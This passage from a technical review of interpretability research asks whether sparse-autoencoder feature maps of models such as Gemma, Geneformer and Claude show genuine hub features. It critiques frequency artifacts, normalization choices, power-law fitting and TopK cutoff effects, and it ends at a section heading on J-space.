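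The claim that the hubs are scale-free concerns the distribution of degrees. The exponent of about 1.35 that Deng and Jin highlight instead describes how many boxes of a given diameter are needed to cover the network. That number is proportional to the diameter raised to the power −1.35, so doubling the diameter divides it by about 2.5. This relationship holds only at distances smaller than a typical community, and it does not show whether the degrees follow a power law. Showing that would require fitting a power law to the degrees and finding that it does better than a log-normal. Broido and Clauset found that few real networks pass such tests.

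The networks also have a single peak in what Deng and Jin call heat capacity, which is based on how a signal spreads through the network over time. Such a peak normally marks a characteristic scale, whereas a network that looked the same at every scale would have a flat curve. "Scale-free" can therefore apply at most to the degrees, not to the organization of the network as a whole. This is compatible with the claim about hubs, because a network can have both power-law degrees and communities of a typical size.

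The resemblance to the cortex may partly come from the method, since neuroscientists also build many of their networks from correlated activity. If features A and B have a correlation of 0.8, and so do B and C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.28, whatever the features represent. Networks built from correlations therefore tend to contain many triangles, which form the "tight local clusters" of a small-world network. *A Path Already Walked* requires a comparison with random networks of the same density. A stricter comparison would shuffle the activations and rebuild the network, because that would produce the same kind of triangles.

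Other work suggests that co-activation captures some real organization, at least for groups of features. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that clusters of features that occur together also point in similar directions, far more than chance would predict. Features for mathematics and code form one such cluster, or "lobe". *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) linked co-active features across the layers of Gemma 2 2B, found components that corresponded to a particular word or language, and intervened on them to change the model's output.

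But that graph can't be used to look for hubs, because Deng, Hu and colleagues first removed every feature active on more than 1% of tokens, which they considered too generic to interpret. Those features probably also have the most co-activation edges, though how much of a hub's degree comes from its frequency alone is a separate question.

### An intervention map of Geneformer

The most thorough intervention map is of Geneformer, a transformer trained on about 100 million measurements of gene activity in single cells, with genes in place of words. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) uses SAE features as the nodes, with 4,608 in each of the model's 18 layers. Kendiukhov ran the model on data from 20 cells of a human cell line, deleted one at a time all 4,065 layer 5 features that were active often enough to test, and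 measured how the features in layers 6, 11 and 17 changed.

An edge means that deleting one feature caused a fairly consistent change of more than half a standard deviation in a downstream feature. The map has 1,393,850 edges, an average of 343 per deleted feature, with a median of 284 and a maximum of 2,138. Each deleted feature could have up to 13,824 edges, one for every feature in the three downstream layers, so the average one affects 2.5% of its possible targets and the best-connected one affects 15%. Half of the edges go to layer 6, and only 18% reach layer 17.

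Seventy-two features (1.8%) have more than 1,000 edges. Kendiukhov calls the distribution heavy-tailed, compares it to scale-free networks, and suggests that these hubs are "major computational bottlenecks through which information must flow". The feature with the most edges represents negative regulation of gene expression, and the next represents a stage of cell division.

Eight of the top 20 hubs match no known biological process in the databases that Kendiukhov used to label features. Hubs are no less likely to have a label than other features, since 46% of all features lack one and a random set of 20 would include about nine of these. Kendiukhov nonetheless describes the map as dominated by unlabeled hubs, and he takes this as a sign that earlier studies, which traced only labeled features, missed much of what matters. Tracing every feature is still a good idea, because labels evidently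 do not help to find the hubs.

The average degree also depends on the procedure. In an earlier study, Kendiukhov traced 30 features using 200 cells and 12 downstream layers, and found an average of 1,737 edges per feature, about five times as many as in the new map. He suggests that using fewer cells may explain the drop, but most of it probably comes from measuring fewer layers. The average per downstream layer fell only from 145 edges to 114.

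### Is the distribution heavy-tailed?

The published figures allow a rough comparison with an exponential distribution, the benchmark for a heavy tail, because the mean alone determines that distribution. With a mean of 343 edges, the share of features with more than x edges would be e^(−x/343), and the expected maximum of 4,065 values would be about 343 × (ln 4,065 + 0.58), or roughly 3,050 edges.

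| | Geneformer map | Exponential with the same mean |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of edges | 284 | 238 |
| Features with more than 500 edges | 18.7% | 23.3% |
| Features with more than 1,000 edges | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Largest number of edges | 2,138 | about 3,050 |
| Share of edges held by the top 72 features | 6.0–7.2% | 8.9% |

On every line, the real distribution is less extreme than the exponential. The share of edges in the last line is a range because Kendiukhov lists exact degrees only for the top 20 features. The 72 features in this group have between 1,001 and 2,138 edges each, which alone would put their share between 5% and 11% of the total. The exact degrees of the top 20 narrow this to the range shown. Even at the upper end of that range, features outside the group have more than 90% of the edges.

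This comparison could be misleading if most of the distribution were compact but its tail were heavy, which the published figures allow us to check roughly. The number of features falls from 759 above 500 edges to 72 above 1,000, a factor of about 10.5. If the decline continued at the same exponential rate, about 15 features would have 1,327 edges or more, and the largest would have about 2,030. The actual figures are 20 and 2,138. The excess is small enough to be chance, so the tail also looks roughly exponential. The distribution is skewed, with some features much better connected than most, but it shows no sign of the heavy tail that the comparison with scale-free networks implies.

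A proper test would fit several distributions to all 4,065 degrees, which can't be done from the summary figures. The result might also change with a different definition of an edge. The map counts edges regardless of strength, and total strength could be more concentrated than edge count. With only 20 cells, some edges may be noise, and noise spread evenly over the features would make the hubs stand out less. The map also covers only one layer's outgoing edges, in one type of cell.

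Even a heavy tail would not show that the hubs are bottlenecks. Kendiukhov suggests that the model may be unusually fragile to deletion of its 72 hubs, but did not test this. A direct test would delete all 72 together and compare the damage to the model's gene predictions with the damage from deleting 72 random layer-5 features of similar activation. Matching on activation matters because deleting a strongly active feature changes the residual stream more, which alone could give it more edges.

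### What the redundancy ratios mean

Kendiukhov also deleted features in groups of two and three, mostly from the same biological pathway, and compared the combined effect with the sum of the separate effects. For three features, the ratio is

R = |d(ABC)| / (|d(A)| + |d(B)| + |d(C)|)

where d is the change in a downstream feature, measured in standard deviations. The typical ratio was 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triplets. Across eight triplets, the combined effect exceeded the sum in only 7 of 5,000 cases. Kendiukhov concludes that the model is massively redundant and that it has no logical gates that need several features at once.

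The ratios do not really support either conclusion. Suppose a downstream feature needs both A and B. Deleting either one switches it off, and deleting both does nothing more, so the ratio is 0.5. If A and B are spares for each other, only deleting both has an effect, so the combined effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects. Low ratios are therefore more consistent with a downstream feature that needs both A and B than with A and B being spares. They also fit a chain, in which A acts through B and deleting A already removes B's contribution. A chain is plausible because each triplet has one feature in layer 0, one in layer 5 and one in layer 11.

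If the effects of related features overlap this much, adding up the edges of several hubs exaggerates their joint influence, so the degrees of 72 hubs are a poor guide to the effect of deleting all 72.

### Nodes that recur in attribution graphs

An attribution graph describes one prompt, so a feature with many edges in it may be a hub only for that prompt. A hub that many tasks use would have to appear in many graphs. In a simple test of this, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, completes with the word "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Several narrower features, each active in some of the contexts, had looked like a single "say 'during'" feature. Features also became less general as the transcoder got larger.

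This is partly because there are so many features. Their largest transcoder for this model has 30 million, of which about 235 are active at a typical token, so the average feature is active at about one token in 128,000. A dictionary this large will often divide a general function among many features. The twelve prompts could still share a direction in activation space that many different features write to. One candidate is J-space, a set of directions that correspond to words a model is disposed to produce.

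Some features do recur, but researchers often leave them out of their diagrams. In their simplified diagrams, Ameisen and colleagues deliberately omit features that are necessary but "boring", such as those representing that the prompt is a math problem. They also suggest that future work might exclude features present across a whole family of prompts. These omissions make sense for explaining what is distinctive about one answer, but they remove the best candidates for hubs.

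The researchers found some features that collect input from many others within a topic. Features that represent harmful requests receive input from features for many specific kinds of harm, and features that promote a number ending in 5 receive input from features for sums such as 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. These connections hold across prompts because they come from the transcoder's weights. But outside these narrow areas, the researchers found the global connections hard to understand, mainly because many large weights connect features that are never active together.

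Their remedy was to multiply each weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

T(i→j) = V(i→j) · E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

Here V(i→j) is the weight from feature i to feature j, aᵢ and aⱼ are their activations at a token, and E is an average over a large sample of text. If the two features are never active together, T is zero, however large the weight. Suppose V is 0.5, j is equally strong whenever it is active, and i has an activation of 4 on half of those occasions and 0 on the rest. Then T is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Many more of the connections made sense when ranked by T. But some connections with weights close to zero also moved to the top of the ranking because their features were so often active together, so a feature could appear to be a hub mainly because it is often active at the same time as many others. T also handles inhibition badly and leaves out every connection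 that passes through attention.

Adding up T over all of a feature's connections would be one way to measure its average importance over many prompts. Nobody appears to have published such a measurement for a language model, or a count of each feature's edges across a large sample of attribution graphs. The closest work measures how features respond to different prompts, not how many connections they have. In *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi (2025) took the influential features from an attribution graph, tested them on related prompts, and sorted them by whether their responses suggested that they represent a concept, represent a relationship, or promote a particular output. A later version, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, covers four areas of factual knowledge in Gemma 2 2B and uses 45,596 interventions that swap one entity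 for another.

A count of edges would also depend on how the researcher prunes the graphs and trains the transcoder. The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes that contribute least to the output. For one prompt about an acronym, their default setting keeps 55 nodes and a more lenient one keeps 236. In *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, jacobcd52 trained transcoders so that each feature depends on only a few earlier ones, which limits the number of incoming edges.

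The method also misses one important kind of hub. It freezes the attention patterns, so an attribution graph shows what information an attention head moves between tokens, but not why the head attends to those tokens. A massive activation acts mainly by attracting attention, and that effect would not appear as an edge. A later article on the Transformer Circuits Thread extends attribution graphs to explain attention, which could in principle reveal such hubs.

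### Features that are active much of the time

SAEs are supposed to produce features that are rarely active, yet most also contain some that are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. These "dense" features are natural candidates for hubs because they are active together with many others and appear on prompts of every kind, but they might also be a flaw in the SAE. In SAEs for the eighth layer of GPT-2 Small, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that the two densest features were always the same. One became more active toward the end of the text and the other toward the beginning. The ten densest features often included pairs that pointed in almost exactly opposite directions. The less dense member of each pair seemed meaningless, and the paper conjectured that training had failed to find a better solution.

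Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense features come from the SAE or the model in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They took an SAE trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions of its dense features from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, dense ones appeared as before. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense features. Dense features evidently come from particular directions in the residual stream, not from the SAE alone.

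The opposite pairs, however, do come from the SAE. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) analyzed an ideal SAE representing a single variable x. Features can only add to the SAE's constant b. If the penalty on activations is small, the SAE reproduces x almost exactly, and the total activation at each token is |x − b|. The average of |x − b| is smallest when b is the median of x. If x is at its minimum on more than half of tokens, the median equals the minimum, and a single feature can represent everything above it. Otherwise, x is sometimes above the median and sometimes below it, so the SAE needs two features that point in opposite directions. Each is active on at most half of tokens, which explains why dense features are never active on more than 50% of tokens.

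So an opposite pair is the best solution to the SAE's training problem rather than a failure of training. The SAE has split one variable into two features, so a connection map would show one potential hub as two nodes. Consistent with this, the pairs disappear in SAEs whose features can take negative values. Dorrell's analysis concerns an idealized SAE and does not address whether the model uses the variable.

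Sun, Stolfo and colleagues present several kinds of evidence that it does. Some of it is correlational. Some dense features in Gemma 2 2B track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or the whole text, and others respond to nouns, verbs and other content words. In the last layer before the output, 21 dense features, about a fifth of the total there, raise or lower the scores of words that begin with a particular letter.

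The strongest evidence comes from features that affect how confident the model is. Some directions in the residual stream have almost no effect on any particular word's score, but they add to the length of the vector. If the rest of the vector has length 10, adding a component of 7.5 at a right angle to it makes the total length 12.5, so normalization shrinks everything else to 80% of what it would have been. If the better of two candidate words led by 2 in score, its lead falls to 1.6 and its probability falls from 88% to 83%.

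About 40% of the dense features in layer 25 lie noticeably along such directions. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues set the residual stream's component along some of these features to a typical constant value, which removes the information it carries. Doing this to one pair of features made the model's predictions much more confident, while doing it to 50 random features had little effect. Most of the effect disappeared when they held the normalization factor fixed, as the explanation predicts. Like a massive activation, this pair works through normalization, but its value varies with the input and carries information. Other features along these directions had a negligible effect on confidence.

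Sun, Stolfo and colleagues also found dense features in the middle layers whose meaning seems to depend on the text. In one passage, an opposite pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference. When the researchers pushed the residual stream toward one side of such a pair, the model's continuation often shifted to the matching topic. Another language model judged which side each continuation was closer to. For the 11 pairs that responded best, the judge was unsure in 2% to 5% of cases when given examples from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when given examples from other texts. These features may serve as temporary labels for whatever the current topics are. If so, a map that gives each feature one fixed meaning would describe them badly. The researchers cannot rule out that the features instead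 have a general meaning that is hard to put into words.

The researchers say they have explained fewer than half of the dense features, and that some of the rest may be noisy mixtures of rarer ones. Their retraining experiment removed the dense directions from the SAE's training data, not from the model while it was running. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much worse the model would predict text without those directions, or whether removing an equal number of other directions would do as much harm.

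## Can the maps show hubs that are not there?

A feature that is active on a large share of tokens will often be active at the same time as other features by chance. A co-activation map can therefore have hubs even if no feature influences any other. The dictionary of features researchers start from and the way they fit curves to a map can also create or hide hubs.

### Hubs from frequency alone

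Suppose that an SAE's features are active independently of one another. Rank them by how often they are active, and let the feature of rank r be active on a share 0.1/r of tokens. The most common feature is then active on 10% of tokens, the next on 5% and the hundredth on 0.1%. In a million tokens, the features of ranks r and s should coincide about

1,000,000 × (0.1/r) × (0.1/s) = 10,000/(r·s)

times. If the map has an edge wherever the expected number of coincidences is at least 100, ranks r and s share an edge when r·s is at most 100. The feature of rank r therefore has an edge to every rank up to 100/r, apart from itself.

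| Rank | Share of tokens | Number of edges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 99 |
| 2 | 5% | 49 |
| 5 | 2% | 19 |
| 10 | 1% | 9 |
| 50 | 0.2% | 2 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 101 and beyond | below 0.1% | 0 |

This map has 236 edges, and the most common feature has 99 of them. Every edge involves at least one of the nine most common features, because two different ranks of 10 or more have a product of at least 110, which is too large for an edge. About 100/k features have at least k edges, so the degrees follow a power law with an exponent α of about 2. The map looks like a typical scale-free network, even though no two features are correlated and none affects any other.

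The result does not depend on frequencies falling exactly as 1/r. If they fall as 1/r^1.2, ranks r and s share an edge when r·s is at most 46 instead of 100. The map then has fewer edges, but the degrees still fall as 1/r.

Feature frequencies in real SAEs are close to this pattern. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that they roughly follow a power law in the middle range, with exponents between 1.00 and 1.20, although the rarest features are rarer than the power law predicts. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that feature frequencies tend toward Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. SAEs that allotted tokens to features according to Zipf's law preserved the model's predictions better than SAEs that gave every feature the same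 number of tokens.

Any co-activation map built from raw counts should therefore have a few very well-connected features, whatever the network computes. Deng and Jin's study reports scale-free hubs in Gemma 3, but its abstract mentions no correction for how often each feature activates.

### Correcting for frequency

The crudest correction is to leave out common features, as *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* did with its 1% limit. In the example above, that limit would remove the nine most common features, and no edges would remain. But with a hundred times as much text, ranks r and s would share an edge whenever r·s is at most 10,000, and the number of edges per remaining feature would again follow a power law.

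A better approach is to divide each count by something that depends on how common the two features are. The Jaccard index is the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. The phi coefficient (φ) is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. If two features are active on shares p and q of tokens, and both are active on a share c, then

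φ = (c − pq) / √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

The product pq is the overlap expected by chance, so φ is zero for independent features, however common they are. The Jaccard index has no such term. This table compares the two measures for three pairs of features over a million tokens:

| Shares of tokens | Relationship | Coincidences | Jaccard index | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | independent | 5,000 | 0.034 | 0 |
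| 0.2% and 0.1% | independent | 2 | 0.0007 | 0 |
| 10% and 0.1% | the rarer is active only when the other is | 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.095 |

Only the last pair is related, but the raw count and the Jaccard index both rank the first pair higher. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) uses Jaccard normalization "to discount very common features", but this discounts them only partly. The study can also count a feature as present in a whole chapter if it is present in any sentence. This makes the problem worse, because a feature active on a random 0.1% of tokens would be present in over 99% of 5,000-token chapters. The study then keeps only each feature's strongest neighbors, so the number kept partly determines the degrees.

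*MetaSAEs* (2026) uses φ and argues that changes in frequency alone cannot affect it. This is true for independent features but not for related ones. In the last row, the rarer feature fires only when the common one does, yet φ is only 0.095, the highest value possible for two features with those frequencies. A map that kept only edges with φ above 0.2 would omit this one. Because the maximum φ is lowest for links between a general feature and much rarer, more specific ones, a fixed threshold on φ can hide real hubs.

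Rare features cause the opposite problem, because a single chance coincidence can create an edge. In the example, a feature of rank 10,000 is active on ten tokens in a million. If it coincides once with another feature of the same frequency, φ is about 0.1, as high as for the fully dependent pair in the table. Among ranks 5,000 to 16,384, chance would produce about 7,000 coincidences. The resulting false edges are spread too thinly to create hubs, but they could hide a real hub, so a map also needs a minimum number of coincidences per edge.

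Shuffling avoids having to choose a formula. The researcher moves each feature's activations to random tokens, which preserves its frequency but destroys any relationship with other features, and then rebuilds the map. Many repetitions give the range of degrees that each feature's frequency would produce by chance. A feature counts as a hub only if its real degree is well above that range. Moving activations one at a time is too lenient a test, however, because features tend to be active in bursts within a document. Shifting a feature's whole sequence of activations by a random distance preserves most of those bursts.

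Neither φ nor shuffling removes edges that come from a shared cause. Partial correlation measures how much of the correlation between features A and B remains after accounting for a third feature, C:

(ρ_AB − ρ_AC·ρ_BC) / √((1 − ρ_AC²)(1 − ρ_BC²))

Here ρ_AB is the correlation between A and B. If C represents Python code and has a correlation of 0.8 with both A and B, and ρ_AB is 0.64, the result is zero. The edge between A and B disappears while the edges to C remain, which can make a real hub easier to see.

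But partial correlation can also erase a hub that has a near-duplicate. Suppose C and a second feature each have a correlation of 0.6 with A, and 0.99 with each other. Accounting for the second feature reduces the correlation between A and C from 0.6 to 0.05, and accounting for C does the same to the second feature's correlation with A, so both features lose their edges to A. Accounting for all the other features at once is also difficult with 16,384 of them, most of which are inactive at any given token.

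Simple frequency baselines can be hard to outperform even when the aim is not to find hubs. In *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) described each of 2,048 features in GPT-2 Small by a graph of the tokens that occur near its strong activations. They grouped features with similar graphs and checked how often a feature's type, such as punctuation or letters, matched the most common type in its group. The types matched 76.0% of the time when features were grouped by graph, and 85.4% when they were grouped by a plain count of their tokens. Grouping by direction gave 75.4%, but punctuation was apparently the most common type in every group, so labeling every feature "punctuation" would probably have scored about the same. Grouping by graph did separate out some groups of alphabetic features that grouping by direction did not.

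How often a feature is active can also affect intervention maps. Deleting a feature changes nothing on inputs where it is inactive, so a common feature has more chances to show an effect. Kendiukhov used the same 20 cells to test every Geneformer feature, including features active on as little as 0.1% of gene positions. Plotting each feature's number of edges against its frequency would show how much frequency contributes to that number.

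### Fitting a power law

Even if a map's edges are real, its hubs may not be scale-free. The procedure of Clauset and colleagues has three steps. The first is to choose the value x_min above which the power law is supposed to hold, and estimate the exponent from the n values at or above it. For whole numbers such as degrees, their approximate formula is

α ≈ 1 + n / Σ ln(xᵢ / (x_min − ½))

with a standard error of about (α − 1)/√n. In the map of independent features, 16 features have six or more edges. Setting x_min to 6 gives an exponent of 2.09 with a standard error of 0.27, which agrees with the true value of 2.

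The second step tests whether a power law is plausible. One measures the largest gap between the observed cumulative distribution and the fitted one, then does the same for many artificial data sets drawn from the fitted power law. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if 10% or fewer of the artificial data sets have a gap as large as the real data's.

The third step compares the power law with alternatives, such as the exponential and the log-normal, fitted to the same values. For each alternative, the test sums ln(p₁(xᵢ)/p₂(xᵢ)) over all the values, where p₁ is the probability of a value under the power law and p₂ is its probability under the alternative. If the sum differs from zero by more than chance would explain, a positive sum favors the power law and a negative sum favors the alternative. With few data points, the comparison is often inconclusive, and a power law can pass the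 second step only because there is too little data to reject it.

Broido and Clauset applied this procedure to their collection of networks and graded the evidence for a power law in each. Only 29% of the networks met a loose standard, that a power law is plausible for at least half of the simple graphs derived from the network. Requiring at least 50 nodes in the power-law range reduced this to 19%. Also requiring an exponent between 2 and 3, and that no rival fit better, reduced it to 10%. About half of the networks met none of the standards, including one that requires only that the power law fit at least as well as its rivals. An exponential fit better than the power law in 41% of networks and worse in 33%. The procedure even favors the power law, since it selects the part of the data where the power law fits best.

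Critics mostly object to the definition. According to Holme, the most common reply is that "scale-free" describes what a network would approach if it kept growing by the same process, so a finite network can fail the test by accident. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) takes smaller random samples of a network's nodes and checks whether the degree distribution changes with size as expected for a scale-free network. Many of the networks it examined passed. It also warns that the standard tests can wrongly reject a power law when the degrees of neighboring nodes are correlated. *Scale-free Networks Well Done* (2018) allows the distribution to depart from a pure power law at low degrees and concludes that scale-free networks are not rare.

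The argument from growth is hard to apply to feature maps because trained networks do not normally grow. Training a larger dictionary on the same network tends to split existing features rather than add new nodes to the map. The looser definition is easier to apply, since the claim that a few features dominate concerns the features with the most edges, not the many with few.

No published feature map appears to have gone through all three steps. Kendiukhov does not fit a power law or any alternative distribution to the Geneformer degrees, and Deng and Jin mention no comparison with other distributions in their abstract. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* reports power laws for frequencies, not degrees, and its evidence for them is how well a straight line fits on logarithmic axes.

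Even if a map passed the tests, the cause of its degree distribution would still be uncertain. Broido and Clauset point out that the shape of a degree distribution is weak evidence about how a network formed. In the map of independent features, for example, the degrees follow a power law even though the features have no connections. Researchers therefore need to correct for frequency before they fit a curve.

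### Splitting and absorption

The number of edges a feature has also depends on how the SAE divides up what the network represents. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. In Pythia-70M, a small model, jacobcd52 found a feature that responds to capitalized words following "of" and has incoming connections from 169 earlier features. Most of those earlier features respond to "of" in different contexts. A single "of" feature would probably have been enough for this computation.

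Splitting thus makes the later feature look like a hub, although it may depend on only one thing. Splitting also makes the earlier feature look less like a hub. If a single "of" feature would have had 100 outgoing edges, and ten narrower features now have ten each, the map no longer shows a real hub.

In absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general feature's role. Suppose a network represents "animal" and "elephant" by perpendicular directions of length 1, and a text about elephants activates both at strength 1. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs a total strength of 2. If the elephant feature instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can give the same reconstruction at a strength of 1.41 while the animal feature stays off, which lowers the training penalty on total strength. Training therefore favors an "animal" feature that is active for most animals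 but not for elephants.

Absorption can greatly increase the number of edges on an attribution map. Suppose 20 later features depend on whether the text mentions an animal. Without absorption, a single animal feature has 20 outgoing edges to them. If ten species features absorb the animal feature, each of them also has those 20 edges, for a total of 220. On a co-activation map, by contrast, the animal feature loses its edge to the elephant feature because the two are no longer active together. General features are the most natural candidates for hubs, and absorption makes them look less general than the directions they are supposed to represent.

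How often features occur together depends partly on how the SAE is trained. *MetaSAEs* penalizes features that a second SAE can rebuild from other features. In GPT-2 Large, the penalty reduced co-occurrence while the average number of active features per token stayed at 64. Reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. The network was the same in both cases, so a co-activation map can gain or lose edges because of the SAE alone.

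Researchers can check for these effects by rebuilding the map with dictionaries of several sizes and by merging features that seem to represent the same thing. jacobcd52 mentions grouping split features into "supernodes" and training SAEs that learn broad and narrow features together. But there may be no single right level of detail, because a network can use the broad direction in one context and a narrow one in another.

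### SAEs on random networks

A further control is to train the same kind of SAE on a network with random weights. This network has learned nothing, but its input is still real text, in which some words are far more common than others and certain words tend to occur together. Random layers preserve some of that structure, so an SAE trained on their activations can find features that respond to particular words or topics, and a co-activation map of those features may well have hubs and communities.

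Sensible labels on hub features are weak evidence that the network learned to use those features as hubs. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that standard automated scores do not distinguish the features of a trained transformer from those of a random one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses the related question of whether sparse autoencoders do better than random baselines.

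At least one measure of connection does distinguish trained networks from random ones. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one SAE on a layer's input and another on its output, then calculates how much each output feature would change if each input feature changed slightly. The table of these effects, called a Jacobian, had far more entries close to zero in trained language models than in random transformers. Some of the sparsity comes from the method, which rewards SAEs for having few strong connections, but the method was the same for both kinds of network.

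This shows that training affects the pattern of connections, but not that it creates hubs, because the large entries in a sparse table could be spread evenly over the features or concentrated in a few. A test for hubs would compare the degrees of features in trained and random networks, using the same text, dictionary size and edge threshold. Testing a network with trained word vectors but random layers would also help show how much of the pattern comes from the vocabulary alone.

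### Edges that depend on a cutoff

Even a deletion experiment can produce edges that reflect the SAE more than the network. Many SAEs use a rule called TopK, which keeps the k features with the highest positive encoder scores and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k is 2, the three highest scores are 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9, and deleting an earlier feature lowers the second score from 3.0 to 2.8. The second feature drops out, so its activation falls from 3.0 to 0. The third feature takes its place, so its activation rises from 0 to 2.9. A change of 0.2 in one score has changed two activations by about 3 each.

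Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often deleting or weakening one feature changes which features the next layer's SAE selects. The tests used five public pairs of TopK SAEs, each on two neighboring layers of a small Pythia model. Deleting a feature changed the selection in 74% to 89% of cases. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left accounted for an average of 73% to 84% of the total squared change in activation. Reducing a feature by only 10% changed the selection in 19% to 25% of cases.

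Attribution graphs miss these changes because they keep the set of selected features fixed. In the example, such a graph would correctly predict that the second score falls by 0.2, but would put the second feature's activation at 2.8 and leave the third's at 0. Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to each score and then selects the top k again. Li measured each graph's error relative to the size of the true change, so predicting no change gives an error of 1. For one pair of SAEs on Pythia-70M, the median error was 0.739 for the standard graph and 0.121 for the margin graph.

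The problem is much smaller for SAEs that keep every positive score, since their features switch on gradually from zero. The standard graph's error was only 0.075 for the one such pair that Li tested. The margin graph also loses its advantage when a researcher deletes many features at once. When Li deleted all 16 active features at each token in the Pythia-70M pair, the margin graph's error was 0.670, slightly worse than the standard graph's 0.631. This matters for hubs because a fair test of them deletes a whole group of features.

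Surprisingly, the margin graph predicted the features better than the standard graph did, but its predictions were less accurate for the model's output. Li put each graph's predicted activations back into Pythia-70M and compared the effect on the output with the effect of the actual deletion. The task was to choose a verb form that agrees with its subject. The average error was 0.285 for the margin graph and 0.146 for the standard graph, while predicting no change gave 0.237.

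The explanation is that much of the change in features does not correspond to a change in the network. When one feature replaces another, the SAE's reconstruction moves a long way even if the activation it is reconstructing barely moves. In the public TopK pairs, the entering and leaving features implied a change between 1.25 and 1.72 times as large as the real one. A change in the SAE's reconstruction error cancels the excess, but Li's test held that error fixed. The output test covers only one task and one pair of SAEs in a very small model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. (The features near the cutoff also account for much of what a graph loses when Li transfers it from one dictionary seed to another.)

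Some of the 1.4 million edges in Kendiukhov's intervention map of Geneformer may come from features that swapped places near the TopK cutoff. The SAEs keep only the 32 highest-scoring features, and the edges record changes in activation after that selection. The requirement that each change be fairly consistent should exclude occasional swaps, but not those that happen whenever a particular feature is missing. Deleting a strongly active feature will usually push more features across the cutoff, which could give that feature extra edges. Recounting the edges from the scores before selection would show how many remain.

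## Weight tests of broadcasting: shared directions rather than single hubs

On the maps in the last two sections, a hub is always a single feature. A language model could also have a hub made up of a common set of directions in the residual stream that many components write to and read from. The set would stay the same while the directions in use changed from word to word. Plain text files connect many computer programs in a similar way, because the programs exchange data in a shared format and no single file matters much.

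*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence for such a format in Anthropic's Claude models. The idea comes from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain's specialized systems work mostly in isolation and share a small amount of information through a common "workspace". Some of the evidence comes from the models' weights, so it does not depend on which features are active together.

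### The Jacobian lens

Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, looks for directions that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either now or later in the text. Suppose a researcher nudges the residual stream slightly at layer ℓ and token position t. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and changes the final residual vector at that position and at later ones. For a small enough nudge, the change is proportional to the nudge, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes it. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over 1,000 text samples:

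J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual vector at layer ℓ and position t, and E is the average over texts, starting positions t and all positions t′ from t onward. W is the model's final matrix, which produces a score for each vocabulary token. The product W·J_ℓ has one row per token, and each row is a direction in the residual stream at layer ℓ, called the J-lens vector for that token. On average, a small change to the residual vector in that direction raises the token's present and future scores more than an equally large change in any other direction.

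The averaging removes effects that depend on one context. If a direction raises the score of "dog" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its average effect is zero, so it does not contribute to the J-lens vector for "dog".

Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual final steps gives a ranked list of words that shows what the activation contains. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and works less well in earlier layers. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list at intermediate layers includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the activation's "spider" component with an "ant" component changes the answer from 8 to 6.

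Gurnee and colleagues used such swaps to test whether different tasks use the same vector. Replacing the "France" vector with the "China" vector changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the matching answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. At ordinary strength, the swap worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none of 48 for numbers. Country vectors thus come close to being hubs, in the sense that many tasks use them, but vectors for small numbers do not, perhaps because the model represents numbers in some other way.

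### J-space and its capacity

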